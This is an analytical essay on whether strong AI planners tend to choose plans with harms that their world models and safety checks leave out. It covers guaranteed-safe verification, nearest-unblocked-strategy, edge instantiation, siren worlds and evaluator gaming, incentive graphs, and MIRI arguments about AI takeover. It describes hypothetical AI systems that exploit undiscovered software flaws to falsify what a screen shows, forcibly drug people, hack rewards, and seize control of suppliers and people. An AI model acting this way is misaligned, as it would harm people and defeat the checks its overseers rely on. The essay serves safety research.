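# Whether capable planners seek out hidden harms or merely fail to avoid them

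## What the two sides disagree about

A planner is a system that searches among possible courses of action and picks the one with the best score. Route finders, chess programs and factory schedulers are planners, and so is an AI agent that compares several ways of doing a job before starting. The score, or objective, might be minutes of travel, games won or orders shipped. Since the planner has to rank plans before anyone carries them out, it needs a world model, a description of the world that it uses to predict what each plan will do. Every world model leaves things out. A road map doesn't show potholes, and a scheduler's list of machines usually doesn't record which ones leak oil.

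The omissions matter to AI safety because one way to keep a powerful planner safe is to check its plans against a world model and carry out only those that pass. Both sides agree that a plan can pass and still do damage in the details that the model omits. They disagree about whether optimization makes such damage more likely. Some think that a strong search systematically favours plans that cause it, and others think that it is incidental and rare. The answer affects how much confidence a passed check justifies. It also affects testing, because testing a random sample of plans reveals little about the chosen plan if the search favours harmful ones.

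### Checking a plan against a model

The most developed version of the check is called guaranteed-safe AI. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) build it from three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the outside world. The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces an auditable certificate that the system (or one of its outputs) satisfies the specification relative to the world model. The certificate can be a full proof or only an upper bound on the probability of a violation. In their DNA synthesis example, the world model covers how molecular structure relates to disease, the specification rules out sequences that could help someone make a pathogen, and a sequence passes only if its risk stays under a conservative bound.

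Most of the difficulty comes from the phrase "relative to the world model". Dalrymple and colleagues ask for a model that is fine-grained enough to express the specification, covers all future effects relevant to it, and, where feasible, errs on the side of allowing for too much. They do not ask for a complete model of the world, which nobody could build. Since nobody can predict human behaviour well, the model can list things a person might do, and the verifier then has to confirm that the plan meets the specification for each of them.

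They give an exact condition for the most demanding kind of model, which they call sound abstraction. The model's states are coarser than the real ones, and each real state has model states that can stand for it. The abstraction is sound if, roughly, whenever the world moves from one real state to another, the model allows every model state that can stand for the new one to follow from a model state that can stand for the old one. Whatever happens in the world then has a counterpart among the futures that the verifier covered.

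That is a strong property, but it leaves a gap because two real states can share one model state. If the specification marks the shared state as acceptable and one of the two real states is a disaster, the proof still holds and the disaster can still happen. A *sub-state* is a real difference between situations that the world model treats as the same, and a *hidden harm* is damage that lies in a sub-state and so appears in neither the model nor the specification. Requiring the model to be detailed enough to express the specification helps only with harms that somebody thought to specify.

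### A flaw that nobody has found

Suppose you want only a screen that truthfully shows which program is running on your computer, and an assurance that no plan of the AI's will falsify what it shows. Software contains flaws that its makers have not discovered, which security people call zero-days because the makers have had zero days to fix them. A plan that exploits one could leave the screen showing a harmless program while a different program runs.

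A world model might describe the computer roughly as its manual does, in terms of processes, files and permissions. A healthy machine and one with quietly altered memory look identical in that description. The difference between them is a sub-state, and the false display is a hidden harm. This raises the question of whether the formal model must contain every unknown flaw in order to flag a plan that uses one. If it must, the idea faces a serious problem, because the only alternative to listing unknown flaws seems to be formally verified software running on formally verified hardware, and it is far from clear that anyone can supply that at a price close to an ordinary computer's.

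The usual answer is that the model only has to return "cannot rule this out" when a plan goes beyond the cases where its predictions are reliable, even if it doesn't recognise the flaw. A plan to save a text file would pass, but a plan to send a driver malformed input of unusual length would not, whether or not the driver has a flaw. Program analysis tools already work in much the same way. They over-approximate what a program might do, at the expense of some false alarms.

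People disagree about how much useful work this sort of caution would prevent. Useful work on a computer consists largely of running code. If the model cannot distinguish harmless code from code that exploits a flaw, its users must either refuse nearly everything or allow plans that the model cannot show to be safe. Assessing actions instead of machines helps, because it is easier to establish that a step is very unlikely to touch a flaw than that a machine has no flaws. Narrow safety requirements also help. Proving that an AI system never sends data outside one channel may require little knowledge of the world, while proving that its advice never manipulates anyone requires a great deal, and it is hard to see where to start.

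Proofs may be getting easier to produce. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £22 million into eight projects that test whether AI can help to produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware, according to the page for *Safeguarded AI*, the ARIA programme that grew up around these ideas. A partial precedent is an American military programme whose verified components, including a small operating-system kernel, withstood sustained attack on real systems, among them a manned helicopter. ARIA's programme thesis of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, cites that result and adds that the effort of proof has historically scaled badly with the size of the system. In it, the programme's director, Nora Ammann, also writes that timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind such checks has become less likely, and partly for that reason the programme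 now concentrates on cybersecurity first. As proofs become easier to produce, Ammann expects trust to concentrate in the specifications and the assumptions around them. Those are where hidden harms lie, so easier proofs make the question about sub-states more pressing.

### Two views of what the search does

Some sub-states will remain under any model that people can practically build. Proponents of the view that search selects harms argue that a strong search raises its score as far as the limits represented in the model and the specification allow. The easiest remaining gains then often come from harming something that neither represents. On this view, the highest-ranked plans therefore carry hidden harm more often than ordinary plans do, and a better search makes the problem worse.

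One side argues that the harms are accidental. A detail that the model leaves out cannot affect how the planner scores its plans, so the search does not favor plans that do damage there. On this view, better planning does not make such damage more frequent, and ordinary care can keep it rare.

The best-known illustration of the selection view is *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment. In its example, programmers give an AI system the goal of human happiness, find that it plans to administer heroin, and add a penalty for that. The search then selects cocaine, later a new drug that nobody has listed, and later still a plan to pay humans to administer the heroin. The entry gives three conditions for this pattern: the search can reach a close neighbour of the blocked option by the same criterion that favoured the original, the domain is too rich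 for anyone to list all the neighbours, and the designers lack an exact statement of what they value. In noughts and crosses, by contrast, forbidding the centre square works because you can inspect the whole game.

The heroin story works because the drug produces the happiness that the score measures, so the harm and the high score have the same source. In the computer example, it is much less obvious that falsifying the screen raises the planner's score, and people who think hidden harms are incidental usually have cases like that in mind. Each side can therefore be right about its own examples. Dalrymple and colleagues accept part of the selection view, at least for specifications. A proxy, meaning a measurable stand-in for what people want, may track harm well in normal situations but stop tracking it once it becomes a target. They conclude that a specification may have to be highly accurate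 when it constrains a strong planner. They also want specifications to be bounded, so that a system can satisfy one completely and then stop putting pressure on it.

They offer a simple calculation for the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a plan that provably satisfies the specification over $n$ steps satisfies it in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. For an error rate of one in a thousand and a hundred steps, that is about 90 per cent. The arithmetic is correct, but $\epsilon$ has to hold for the plan that the planner chooses. An error rate measured on ordinary plans applies to that plan only if the search does not favour the places where the model is wrong, which is the point in dispute.

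### What "seeking a harm" can mean

People who say that a planner "seeks out" harm can mean different things. A harm is *aimed-at* if the planner brings it about as an end or as a means to a high score. It is *selected* if it is more common among chosen plans because it correlates with a high score, whether or not anything aims at it. It is *incidental* if its frequency does not depend on how hard the planner selects for score.

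Philosophers of biology long ago had to separate aiming from selecting, and Elliott Sober uses a toy to show the difference. In Jerry Fodor's retelling, a mixed batch of marbles goes through a filter with round holes. Every round marble happens to be red and every square one is another colour, so only red marbles come out. Yet the filter sorts for shape, since a round green marble would have gone through too. *From Toys to Games* draws the same distinction between a trait that helps cause success and one that merely accompanies such a trait. Similarly, if most high-scoring plans contain hidden harm, a planner that selects for high scores will pass mostly harmful plans even though nothing in it responds to harm.

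For aiming there is a formal test. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, draw a decision problem as a graph, with arrows from causes to effects, a node $D$ for the decision and a node $U$ for the score (they say utility). They then ask whether the agent's choice would matter if it could influence some variable $X$ separately from everything else it influences. In symbols, there is an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if every optimal policy $\pi^*$ (a policy being a rule for choosing the decision) satisfies

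$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U_{X_d}\mid \mathrm{pa}^D\,]\;\neq\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U\mid \mathrm{pa}^D\,].$$

Here $\mathrm{pa}^D$ is what the agent observes before deciding, and $U_{X_d}$ is the score that results when $X$ takes the value it would have had under a different decision $d$ while everything else follows the actual decision. If this substitution changes the expected score, the agent has an incentive to control $X$ as a means of getting score. Everitt and colleagues prove that a graph permits such an incentive exactly when it contains a directed path from the decision through $X$ to the score. Even with such a path, particular numerical values in the model may cancel the incentive.

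Their main example is a system that recommends posts and is scored on clicks. Posts influence the user's opinions, which in turn influence clicks, so the system may have an incentive to shape those opinions, perhaps because emotional users click more predictably. The suggested fix is to score the system on the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original preferences. This removes the incentive because changes in the user's opinions no longer affect the score.

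Removing the incentive does not necessarily remove the harm, because the posts still change opinions. If the posts with the most predicted clicks also happen to be the polarising ones, the repaired system will go on choosing them, though no longer because they polarise. Everitt and colleagues state that the test leaves out such side effects, because all optimal policies may push $X$ the same way even when there is no incentive to do so. The test also requires someone to know the causal graph already, and the graph does not show which of two incentives is stronger. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) gets closer to the everyday idea of intention because it considers the agent's reasons for choosing its policy, while the control incentive concerns only what optimal policies would gain or lose from control. However, the paper arrives at the same kind of graphical criterion, and an outcome still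 counts as intended only if it is instrumental to the score.

For hidden harm, the test supports the incidental view if the planner calculates its score wholly inside a world model that has no variable for some sub-state. No path can then run through that sub-state to the score, so the planner cannot aim at damage there. There are two exceptions. The score may come from the world instead of the model, as when it depends on real clicks or a person's approval of the finished work. Or the AI system that proposes the plans may have information that the model used for checking lacks. Guaranteed-safe AI permits this because it places no conditions on how the proposing system came about. If an AI system has found the flaw in your computer and its reward depends on what your screen shows, it has a path to that reward through the altered memory.

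Closing every path still does not settle whether a harm is selected, because the decision affects both the score and the sub-state by separate routes, and this common cause alone can make them correlate. For example, a plan that skips a program's memory checks improves its speed, which is modelled, but weakens the machine's security, which is not.

### Measuring selection

To tell whether a planner selects for hidden harm, we need to know how often such harm occurs among plans drawn without regard to the score. This frequency is the *base rate*, $b$. The *relative risk* is the frequency of hidden harm among chosen plans divided by $b$. If the relative risk is above 1, the planner selects for the harm. If it is near 1, the harm is incidental, and if it is below 1, the planner's choices avoid the harm. A planner can avoid harm this way without any safety measure. For example, a score that rewards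 short plans may also favour plans that disturb less.

What pushes the ratio up or down is a covariance. Let $H$ be 1 for a plan with a hidden harm and 0 for a plan without one, and let $w$ be the plan's chance of being the planner's choice divided by its chance of coming up in the draw, so that $w$ averages 1 over the draw. The frequency of harm among chosen plans is then the average of $wH$, and since $\mathrm{Cov}(w,H)=\mathbb{E}[wH]-b$,

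$$\text{relative risk}\;=\;\frac{\mathbb{E}[wH]}{b}\;=\;1+\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,H)}{b}.$$

This is a special case of the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe evolution. *Is information a selectable trait?* (2014) gives the usual form, $\bar w\,\Delta\bar z=\mathrm{cov}(w,z)+\mathbb{E}(w\,\Delta z)$, where $z$ is a trait and $w$ is fitness, and notes that the trait can be anything and can correlate with fitness positively, negatively or not at all. The last term covers changes between parent and offspring, such as mutations. It is zero here if someone carries out the plan that the planner chose. *A generalized Price equation for fuzzy set-mappings* (2023) puts the equation in a form that applies to cultural selection and learning by reward as well as to genes.

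To get from $w$ to the score itself, suppose the planner picks each plan with a weight proportional to $e^{\beta s}$, where $s$ is the plan's score and $\beta$ is the strength of selection. At $\beta=0$ the choice ignores the score, and as $\beta$ grows it closes in on the top-scoring plans. Differentiating the frequency of harm gives

$$\frac{d}{d\beta}\,P_\beta(H=1)\;=\;\mathrm{Cov}_\beta(s,H),$$

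with the covariance taken across the available plans as weighted at that strength. If score and harm go together, more optimization brings more hidden harm. If the covariance is zero at every strength, the frequency stays at the base rate, which is just the definition of incidental harm. If it is negative, optimization makes things safer.

The subscript on the covariance matters because the plans still in contention change as selection gets stronger, and the covariance can change sign with them. Harmful shortcuts might be common among fairly good plans and absent from the very best, or the reverse. A correlation measured across all plans therefore predicts the effect of weak selection but may mislead about strong selection. The formula also doesn't explain the mechanism. *Natural selection. V. How to read the fundamental equations of evolutionary change* (2012) remarks that to call selection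 a covariance "is simply to express an algebraic relation". Finding out why score and harm should go together in a given kind of task requires examining the task itself.

### Base rates and fair comparisons

A relative risk of 1 is compatible with any amount of damage. Builders who dig foundations without a map of the buried cables cut them at whatever rate cables lie under building sites. If that is three sites in ten, the harm is frequent, even though it is incidental and the builders are not seeking cables out. People who think hidden harms are incidental often also think they are rare, but these are separate claims and need separate evidence.

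*The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, a 2023 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), contains the extreme case: a plan drawn at random from all the plans anyone could write down that would achieve some superhumanly hard technological goal, such as a fast-running emulation of a whole human brain. The essay argues that carrying out this plan would very probably kill everyone, because plans that succeed at something so hard tend to gather resources and remove threats, and humans are made of resources and can be threats. A random draw involves no malice and no preference among the successful plans. The chosen plan is therefore exactly as likely to be harmful as successful plans in general (a relative risk of 1), but on this argument harm is still close to certain.

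The same harm has a very large relative risk when the baseline is all writable plans. Most strings of instructions achieve nothing and so do little harm; a robot following random motor commands mostly twitches. Any competent agent looks dangerous by that standard, including a careful civil engineer. Suppose hidden damage occurs in one in a thousand random plans, one in twenty plans that get the job done, and one in twenty of the planner's choices. The relative risk is then 50 against the random plans and 1 against the successful ones. Plans of equal achievement are the fairer comparison because only they show whether the search itself favors harmful plans.

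Comparing plans at "equal achievement" is useful when the other plans accomplish the same task by different means, such as plans from people who know the job or from a weaker search that stops when the result is good enough. Requiring identical scores would make the relative risk 1 by construction, because a planner that ranks by score alone is indifferent among plans with the same score. Matching plans by task still hides harm that comes from the achievement itself, as in MIRI's argument, because that harm is counted in the base rate. In such cases, a relative risk near 1 means only that the planner is no worse than other ways of reaching the goal, which may still not be worth reaching.

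Doing nothing is a better baseline for deciding whether to run a particular plan. Ammann mentions specifications that cap the probability of a harmful outcome relative to that baseline. This comparison counts all the harm the plan adds, which is what the people affected care about, but it cannot separate harm caused by the search from harm that comes with the task.

Some of the disagreement about planners is about where successful plans come from. Critics of the random-plan argument say that random plans are a poor guide to plans produced by a deliberate process. They compare plans to computer programs: nearly all random programs crash, while most programs that people write and sell do not. MIRI replies that current machine learning produces things more like randomly sampled plans than like the plans a civilization of brilliant humans would write. If that is right, the lethal plan has a relative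 risk of 1 compared with random successful plans, and a very high relative risk compared with the plans people would have written for the same goal.

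## The case that planning selects for hidden harm

People who hold the selection view expect the relative risk to exceed 1 even against other plans for the same task, and to rise as the search gets stronger. Their reasons are scattered over several essays. Put together, they make an argument with four premises:

1. A planner that achieves something difficult does so by searching over consequences, and it takes whatever means score best.
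2. The score and the safety specification omit some things that people care about, and nobody can list every way of damaging them.
3. The stronger the search, the closer the chosen plan lies to some extreme, including in respects that the score ignores.
4. Extreme values of things that people care about usually mean damage.

The conclusion is that the best-scoring plans carry hidden harm more often than other plans do. Each of the four premises holds only under some conditions. Even if all four hold, the conclusion needs a fifth premise about how the harm affects a plan's score.

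### How difficult things get done

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, defends the first premise in his February 2026 essay *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence). Suppose an AI system can found and run innovative companies for years, or invent new scientific paradigms, without help. Choosing actions at random would almost never achieve this, so something must explain how the system finds actions that succeed. Byrnes thinks only two explanations work in practice. Either the system searches for actions whose consequences fulfil its objective, or it has learned to predict what a skilled person would do and does that.

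Byrnes writes that model-based planners and reinforcement-learning agents (systems trained by rewarding results) are meant to maximise an objective "by any means available", so they will be ruthless unless someone prevents it. Given an objective as mild as making people happy, such a system maximises the probability that they are happy, which it might do by forcibly drugging them. Given a rule against lying, it tries only to avoid getting caught.

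Byrnes concedes that a system that imitates people does not become ruthless by default, because most people aren't ruthless, and he thinks that language models get nearly all their abilities from imitation. His prediction concerns a different kind of AI system, or language models that someone has altered until search drives their behavior. To explain why he expects one or the other to emerge, he imagines sealing millions of AI systems in a virtual world for thousands of years and then checking whether they have built new sciences. Some process has to determine which new ideas the systems keep. Byrnes argues that this process amounts to an objective, and that over the centuries it would override whatever the systems had first learned from people.

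Readers of the essay asked why there should be only two explanations. Byrnes replied that conventional programming can also do impressive things, though not reach superintelligence, and that he would probably have heard of any other serious approach. This only weakly supports the claim that there are just two. Mixed approaches are a bigger problem for his argument, because developers can start from imitation, add reinforcement learning and keep training for good character throughout. One commenter gives better than even odds that this produces AI systems that are simply nice. Byrnes did say it would count against his view, and "definitely" confuse him, if a company trained a model by reinforcement learning alone, with no imitation, and it turned out not to be ruthless.

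People also complicate the argument, since they search over consequences and mostly don't behave this way. Byrnes attributes this to evolved social instincts that nobody yet knows how to reproduce. If so, the first premise is true of planners whose objectives lack anything like those instincts, and search alone is not the cause.

Imitation may offer less protection than Byrnes allows. In the short story that opens *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, someone asks a text predictor with no goals or memory how to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow. It answers with a short script that prompts the predictor for ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs the code. Anyone who runs the script turns the predictor into a rough planner. The later stages of the story, in which the script rebuilds itself and spreads across a computing cluster, are conjecture. The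 first stage is easy to believe, because putting a predictor in a loop that tries things out takes only a few lines of code.

All this concerns whether a planner will reject a harmful means that scores well. Whether harmful means do score well is a separate question, and Byrnes's drug example and the heroin story are both set up so that they do.

### Forbidding one route at a time

The best-known version of the second premise is the heroin story told by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI. After a patch blocks one plan, the planner may settle on something acceptable, and turn to a plan similar to the blocked one only when it gets smarter or gains new options.

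The quiet period after a patch is worrying because good behaviour then shows only that no harmful plan currently within reach scores better than the acceptable one. On Arbital, Yudkowsky draws a parallel with human behaviour: when a law bans a lucrative practice, businesses often switch to a similar one that barely complies. He also explains why a handful of labelled examples won't fix the problem. Although "poisonous" is a single word, the set of poisonous molecules has a very complicated shape, and a few samples leave most of its boundary undetermined.

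In the comments on the entry, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed that "maximise this, minus a list of bad things" is a hopeless design, and so doubted that reasonable people would pursue it. Yudkowsky thought they might disagree about whether advanced AI systems will maximise anything over a rich space of options. He expected even systems built around human approval to do so somewhere inside. The second premise is therefore strongest against a specification that lists forbidden outcomes, and weaker against one that permits only well-understood kinds of plan. Yudkowsky recommends the latter, which resembles the check that returns "cannot rule this out".

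When a plan is blocked, the search tends towards a neighbouring plan that keeps whatever made the original score well, which may or may not be the harm. Suppose a factory's planner proposes pouring used solvent into a river because it costs nothing, and the managers forbid it. The next proposal may well be to pour it into a ditch, which is also free. But if a licensed depot was just as cheap and the river only came first on the list, forbidding the river gives the planner no reason to prefer the ditch to the depot.

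### Extremes

The third premise comes from a remark by the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) that people in the field often quote. In *Of myths and moonshine*, he writes that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables it can affect "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may hate the result.

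Yudkowsky calls the problem edge instantiation. An early AI safety proposal was to give AI systems the goal of making people smile, and he replied that a powerful enough system would fill the universe with tiny molecular smiley faces. In Arbital's *Edge instantiation*, he argues that ambiguity only partly explains this result. A planner that picked at random from everything that counts as a smile might produce an odd result now and then, but a planner that maximizes the number of smiles produces one systematically.

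The arithmetic shows why. With an amount of material $M$ and an amount $v$ in each face, the number of faces is

$$N=\frac{M}{v},$$

so maximising $N$ pushes $v$ down to the smallest thing that still counts as a smiling face. Size doesn't appear in the objective, but it affects the objective because all the faces draw on the same material. Now suppose that faces can be any colour and that colour costs nothing. Every colour gives the same $N$. The maximum leaves colour open, and the planner will settle it by some accident of how it breaks ties. Russell's "often" has to cover both kinds of variable, and only the first kind gets pushed anywhere.

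The planner in the example also has less information about hidden harm than about size. Its model includes the size of the faces, although its score ignores it, but contains nothing about a sub-state. Planning can therefore select for hidden harm only through something the model does represent, such as a price or a running time, that happens to correlate with the damage.

A planner can go to extremes even when its goal is limited. Yudkowsky's example is the sorcerer's apprentice, who has to fill a cauldron. Suppose the planner scores 1 if the cauldron holds at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise. Water beyond four buckets adds nothing to the score, but the planner can still raise its expected score by making success more certain. If building extra robots to keep refilling the cauldron raises the probability of success from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent, the planner will prefer the plan that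 includes them.

Stuart Armstrong generalises the point in *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*. He grants that Russell's claim is not obvious when the target is an ordinary one, such as a factory's usual output of widgets. But let $X$ be the output, $T$ the target, and $-(X-T)^2$ the score. The expected score is then

$$-(\mathbb{E}[X]-T)^2-\mathrm{Var}(X).$$

Normal work can bring the first term to zero, but the second, the variance, keeps falling as the planner removes sources of random disturbance. An ordinary target therefore reintroduces an extreme one, an unusually low variance. This gives the planner reason to build spare capacity, then to control its suppliers, and eventually to control people who might interfere.

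Armstrong's argument is strongest when the score contains only the target. The robots at the cauldron add 0.0009 to the expected score, so a penalty of 0.001 for building them would be enough to stop the plan. Real objectives usually count time and money too, which makes the last few decimal places of certainty not worth pursuing.

*AGI is likely to be cautious* objects that Russell's claim fails in realistic cases, because extreme values are likely only if the planner knows its environment perfectly. A planner that is unsure what an extreme plan would do has a reason to prefer a familiar one. This is a fair point where the planner's model includes the uncertainty, but it gives no protection where the model is confidently wrong, as it can be about a sub-state. Under Armstrong's formula, an uncertain planner also has a motive to get more control.

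The fourth premise is fairly safe for things that have to stay within a range, such as the temperature of a room or the oxygen in its air, because almost any extreme is bad. It is less safe for things that are good at one extreme and bad at the other. For example, a planner that ignores pollution might eliminate it as a by-product of saving fuel.

### Plans that look better than they are

Another argument for this conclusion concerns the evaluator instead of the side effects. In one thought experiment, an evil AI system can only design future worlds and show them to human inspectors, who then choose one. It would design a *siren world*, which is irresistible on inspection but full of misery where the inspectors cannot see. Without the AI system, the siren world is still possible, and a strong enough search for whatever passes inspection will find it, even if nobody meant any harm.

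Siren worlds are presumably rare, because they need both the misery and the machinery to conceal it, so finding one depends on how many worlds a search examines. Suppose one world in $10^{100}$ is acceptable and one in $10^{120}$ is a siren world. A search through $10^{102}$ random worlds will find about a hundred acceptable ones and almost certainly no siren. A search through $10^{121}$ will find about ten sirens, which will rank highest because they look best. The fractions are invented, but ten possible actions at each of 121 steps already give $10^{121}$ plans. On these assumptions, tests that used the weaker search would almost certainly not reveal the harm.

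A milder version of the argument doesn't assume concealed misery. The world that looks best is probably not the best world, so a search for good appearances will probably miss the best one. This is true, but it doesn't show that the search makes things worse. Suppose that appearance and real quality are unrelated among worlds that meet some basic standard. The best-looking of these worlds is then, on average, exactly as good as one picked at random, so the search neither helps nor hurts.

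This argument implies a bad world only if we also assume that appearance and quality compete, for example because effort that goes into looking good can't go into anything else. They sometimes do compete, but a search can also produce goods it wasn't aiming for, as when a search for low infant mortality also delivers clean water.

The same reasoning applies to any system that pursues a high evaluation, whether the evaluator is a person, a trained model or a formula. If the evaluator makes mistakes, some plans get a higher mark than they deserve, and a search over all plans for the highest mark includes those plans and favours them. Simple goals don't help much, because an AI system that maximises a predicted number of diamonds may find a plan that produces something the predictor wrongly counts as diamonds. A system with the goal of planting flowers could fail in a similar way.

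Defenders of this argument distinguish a system that wants diamonds from one that wants a high mark for diamonds. Compare two children: one cares about working hard, and the other cares about what his mother would rate as working hard. They behave alike at first. As the second child learns more about his mother, he finds more ways to get the rating without the work. (Some who make this argument think that AI systems of the first kind would avoid the problem altogether, which puts them partly on the incidental side.)

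This argument has two weaknesses. First, real planners do not examine every plan, and someone who weighs three ways of spending next month is unlikely to find one that badly misleads his own judgement. Second, and more important for hidden harm, a plan can mislead the evaluator without hurting anyone. A plan that scores well because the predictor mistakes glass for diamonds is adversarial, in that it is predicted to succeed but actually fails, yet it wastes only some glass. The argument gives good reason to expect the chosen plan to do worse than predicted, but it gives reason to expect hidden harm only if unseen damage is one of the things that make the evaluation too high.

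### What the damage does for the score

At several points, then, the argument establishes that the planner is indifferent to something and concludes that the planner selects for damage to it. A toy model makes the gap precise. Suppose that damage is present in a fraction $b$ of the available plans, that it is unrelated to everything else that affects the score, and that a plan with damage scores higher by $\Delta$ than the same plan without it. If the planner picks plans with weights proportional to $e^{\beta s}$, as before, then

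$$\text{relative risk}=\frac{e^{\beta\Delta}}{1-b+b\,e^{\beta\Delta}}.$$

Indifference means $\Delta=0$, so the relative risk is exactly 1 however strong the search is. If damage lowers a plan's score, as it does when careless plans also break the planner's own equipment, $\Delta$ is negative and a stronger search reduces the risk. The search selects for harm only when $\Delta$ is positive. With a base rate of 1 per cent and $\beta\Delta=3$, about 17 per cent of chosen plans carry the harm.

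So the missing premise is that damage tends to raise the predicted score. Damage can give the plan a resource, as when a plan cools machines with water that a village needs. It can also replace a measured cost with an unmeasured harm. If a factory machine leaks oil, a schedule that lets the oil run into the ground looks cheaper than one that pays for the repair, but only because the model includes the cost of the repair and leaves out the harm from the oil.

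Nate Soares of MIRI supplies the first kind of link in *But why would the AI kill us?*, which concerns an extremely powerful AI system that is wholly indifferent to people. He argues that such a system could take energy from both the Sun and Earth, in response to the common objection that it would leave Earth alone because the Sun has far more. Living things contain energy, and taking it is worthwhile whenever the yield exceeds the effort of collecting it. The system would also have reason to remove people because they might build a rival. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, he uses terms close to the selection view, saying that if AI systems use the world's resources for their own ends without caring about us, "we tend to die as a side effect."

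Commenting on the essay, Christiano guessed that killing everyone would gain such a system between a billionth and a trillionth more resources, and that keeping Earth habitable would delay it by perhaps a month. He argued that even a tiny preference for or against people would outweigh so small a gain. He still thought an AI takeover had roughly an even chance of killing billions, but mostly for other reasons, above all conflict between powerful AI systems in which a lead of a few days could decide who gets what. Soares replied that he had meant to cover only complete indifference, and that whether an AI system would care slightly is a separate question.

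In the toy model, they disagree about whether a very small $\Delta$ matters. If the score is the share of available resources and $\Delta$ is one billionth, $\beta$ has to reach about a billion before damage triples a plan's odds of being chosen. A pure maximiser, for which $\beta$ is infinite, always takes the extra billionth, but a planner with a little noise in its choices, or a little weight on something else, is hardly affected by it.

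Holders of the selection view reply that the gain is much larger than that for most ambitious tasks, because people already use most of the good land, fresh water, electricity and computing capacity. A plan that achieves much more than its rivals usually uses more of these resources, which leaves less for others. This is plausible for building a city or running an economy, but much less so for saving a text file. How far limits on resources force a link between achieving more and harming others is partly a mathematical question.

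Most of the harms in the crowded-world reply are easy to see. Any reasonable world model contains people, and a specification that requires them to stay alive would reject a plan to dismantle the Sun. For systems that check their plans, the reply therefore works only if the search moves from visible ways of taking what people need to invisible ones, much as it moved from heroin to a drug that nobody had listed. That happens if the invisible ways still bring in most of the gain. Drawing down an aquifer that the model leaves out passes the check and gives the planner as much water as drawing down a reservoir that the model includes, whereas falsifying the display on someone's computer brings in no water.

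## The case that hidden harms are incidental

People who think hidden harms are incidental expect most unmodelled damage to be like falsifying a display, which brings in no water and so doesn't help the planner. Hardly anyone sets out the whole case in one place. Different people believe different parts of it, and some of them would reject the conclusion.

### Errors without a direction

Suppose an AI system consists of a learned world model, a planning engine, and a hand-written objective. Outside a simulation, all three will have faults. The model will be inaccurate, the engine will run out of computing time before examining every option, and the objective may not capture what its author wanted. Defenders of the incidental view argue that only a fault in the objective gives the search a wrong target. An inaccurate model or an incomplete search makes the system worse at its job but doesn't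 by itself make it a strong optimizer for something else.

An obvious objection, as with the diamond predictor, is that inaccuracies matter more as the search gets stronger. Defenders answer that people also have imperfect models of the world and still steer it. That's true, but people compare a handful of plans, so their example is weak evidence about a search that compares billions. The argument also addresses only aimed-at harm, because it gives a reason to doubt that errors create a new goal. A system can keep exactly the goal its designers gave it and still favour harmful plans if harm correlates with the score.

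There is some evidence on whether the errors of real AI systems have a direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ran reasoning models from the summer of 2025 repeatedly on science questions, software repairs and safety questionnaires. They divided the error into bias, where a model goes wrong in the same way every time, and variance, where its results scatter. Their measure is

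$$\text{incoherence}=\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}},$$

which is 0 if all the error is systematic and 1 if all of it is random. On every task, incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. Larger models made more systematic errors on easy questions, but not reliably on hard ones. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate an optimizer moving step by step towards the minimum of a simple function. As the networks got bigger, bias fell much faster than variance, so they learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to get there reliably. The suggested picture of future failures is an industrial accident, in which an AI system running a nuclear power plant gets distracted by French poetry.

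The critic RobertM (2026) objects in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that this technical sense of incoherence differs from the ordinary one. A model that gives a different wrong answer each time to a physics question may not know the answer, which is not evidence about whether it pursues goals coherently. *Another short critique of the Anthropic Hot Mess paper* argues that the experiments do not settle the conclusion. The main experiment sorts questions by how much reasoning they took, and questions that take longer probably differ in other ways, such as difficulty. A further result partly answers this objection, because incoherence also rose sharply when a model happened to reason for longer than its median on the same problem. Sohl-Dickstein, a Hot Mess co-author, replied to critics by calling the effect of model intelligence complex and the effect of task length "extremely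 robust".

If the finding holds for planners, it helps the incidental view in one way, because noisy choices weaken selection. If noise cut $\beta$ to a tenth of its value in the toy model's example, the share of chosen plans with hidden harm would fall from 17 per cent to about 1.3. (The planner also gets worse at its job.)

But random slips also do damage. If each step of a task has a one in a thousand chance of a damaging slip, a task of 500 steps has about a 39 per cent chance of at least one. Hägele and colleagues measured the makeup of errors, not how often they occur. Their method also required tasks with a known right answer, so it could not detect damage that nobody had defined. They warn that their results make reward hacking (getting a high score in a way that defeats the score's purpose) a relatively bigger worry. Even when errors are scattered evenly over repeated runs, a planner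 that picks the best-looking of many plans can favour the errors that raise the score.

### How much a proof can leave out

The case also rests on the claim that most of the world has no bearing on any particular danger. Joar Skalse defended this claim in an online discussion of the guaranteed-safe proposal by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had doubted that anyone could build a suitable world model, even with vast amounts of AI labour, because it would need nearly as much intelligence as the AI system whose plans it checks. Skalse replied that the model has to predict only the variables in the safety specification, and only for the outputs the system may produce.

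Engineers already rely on partial knowledge. They can prove that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a given magnitude without modelling the earth's climate. Cryptographers can prove that a protocol is unbreakable under stated assumptions without predicting the people who use it, and programmers can prove that a program finishes within a fixed time and memory without predicting its inputs. Partial knowledge is often enough in everyday life too. If someone picks a building at random anywhere on earth, you might give any particular floor plan less than a one in a million chance and still be nearly certain that the building has a door and a roof.

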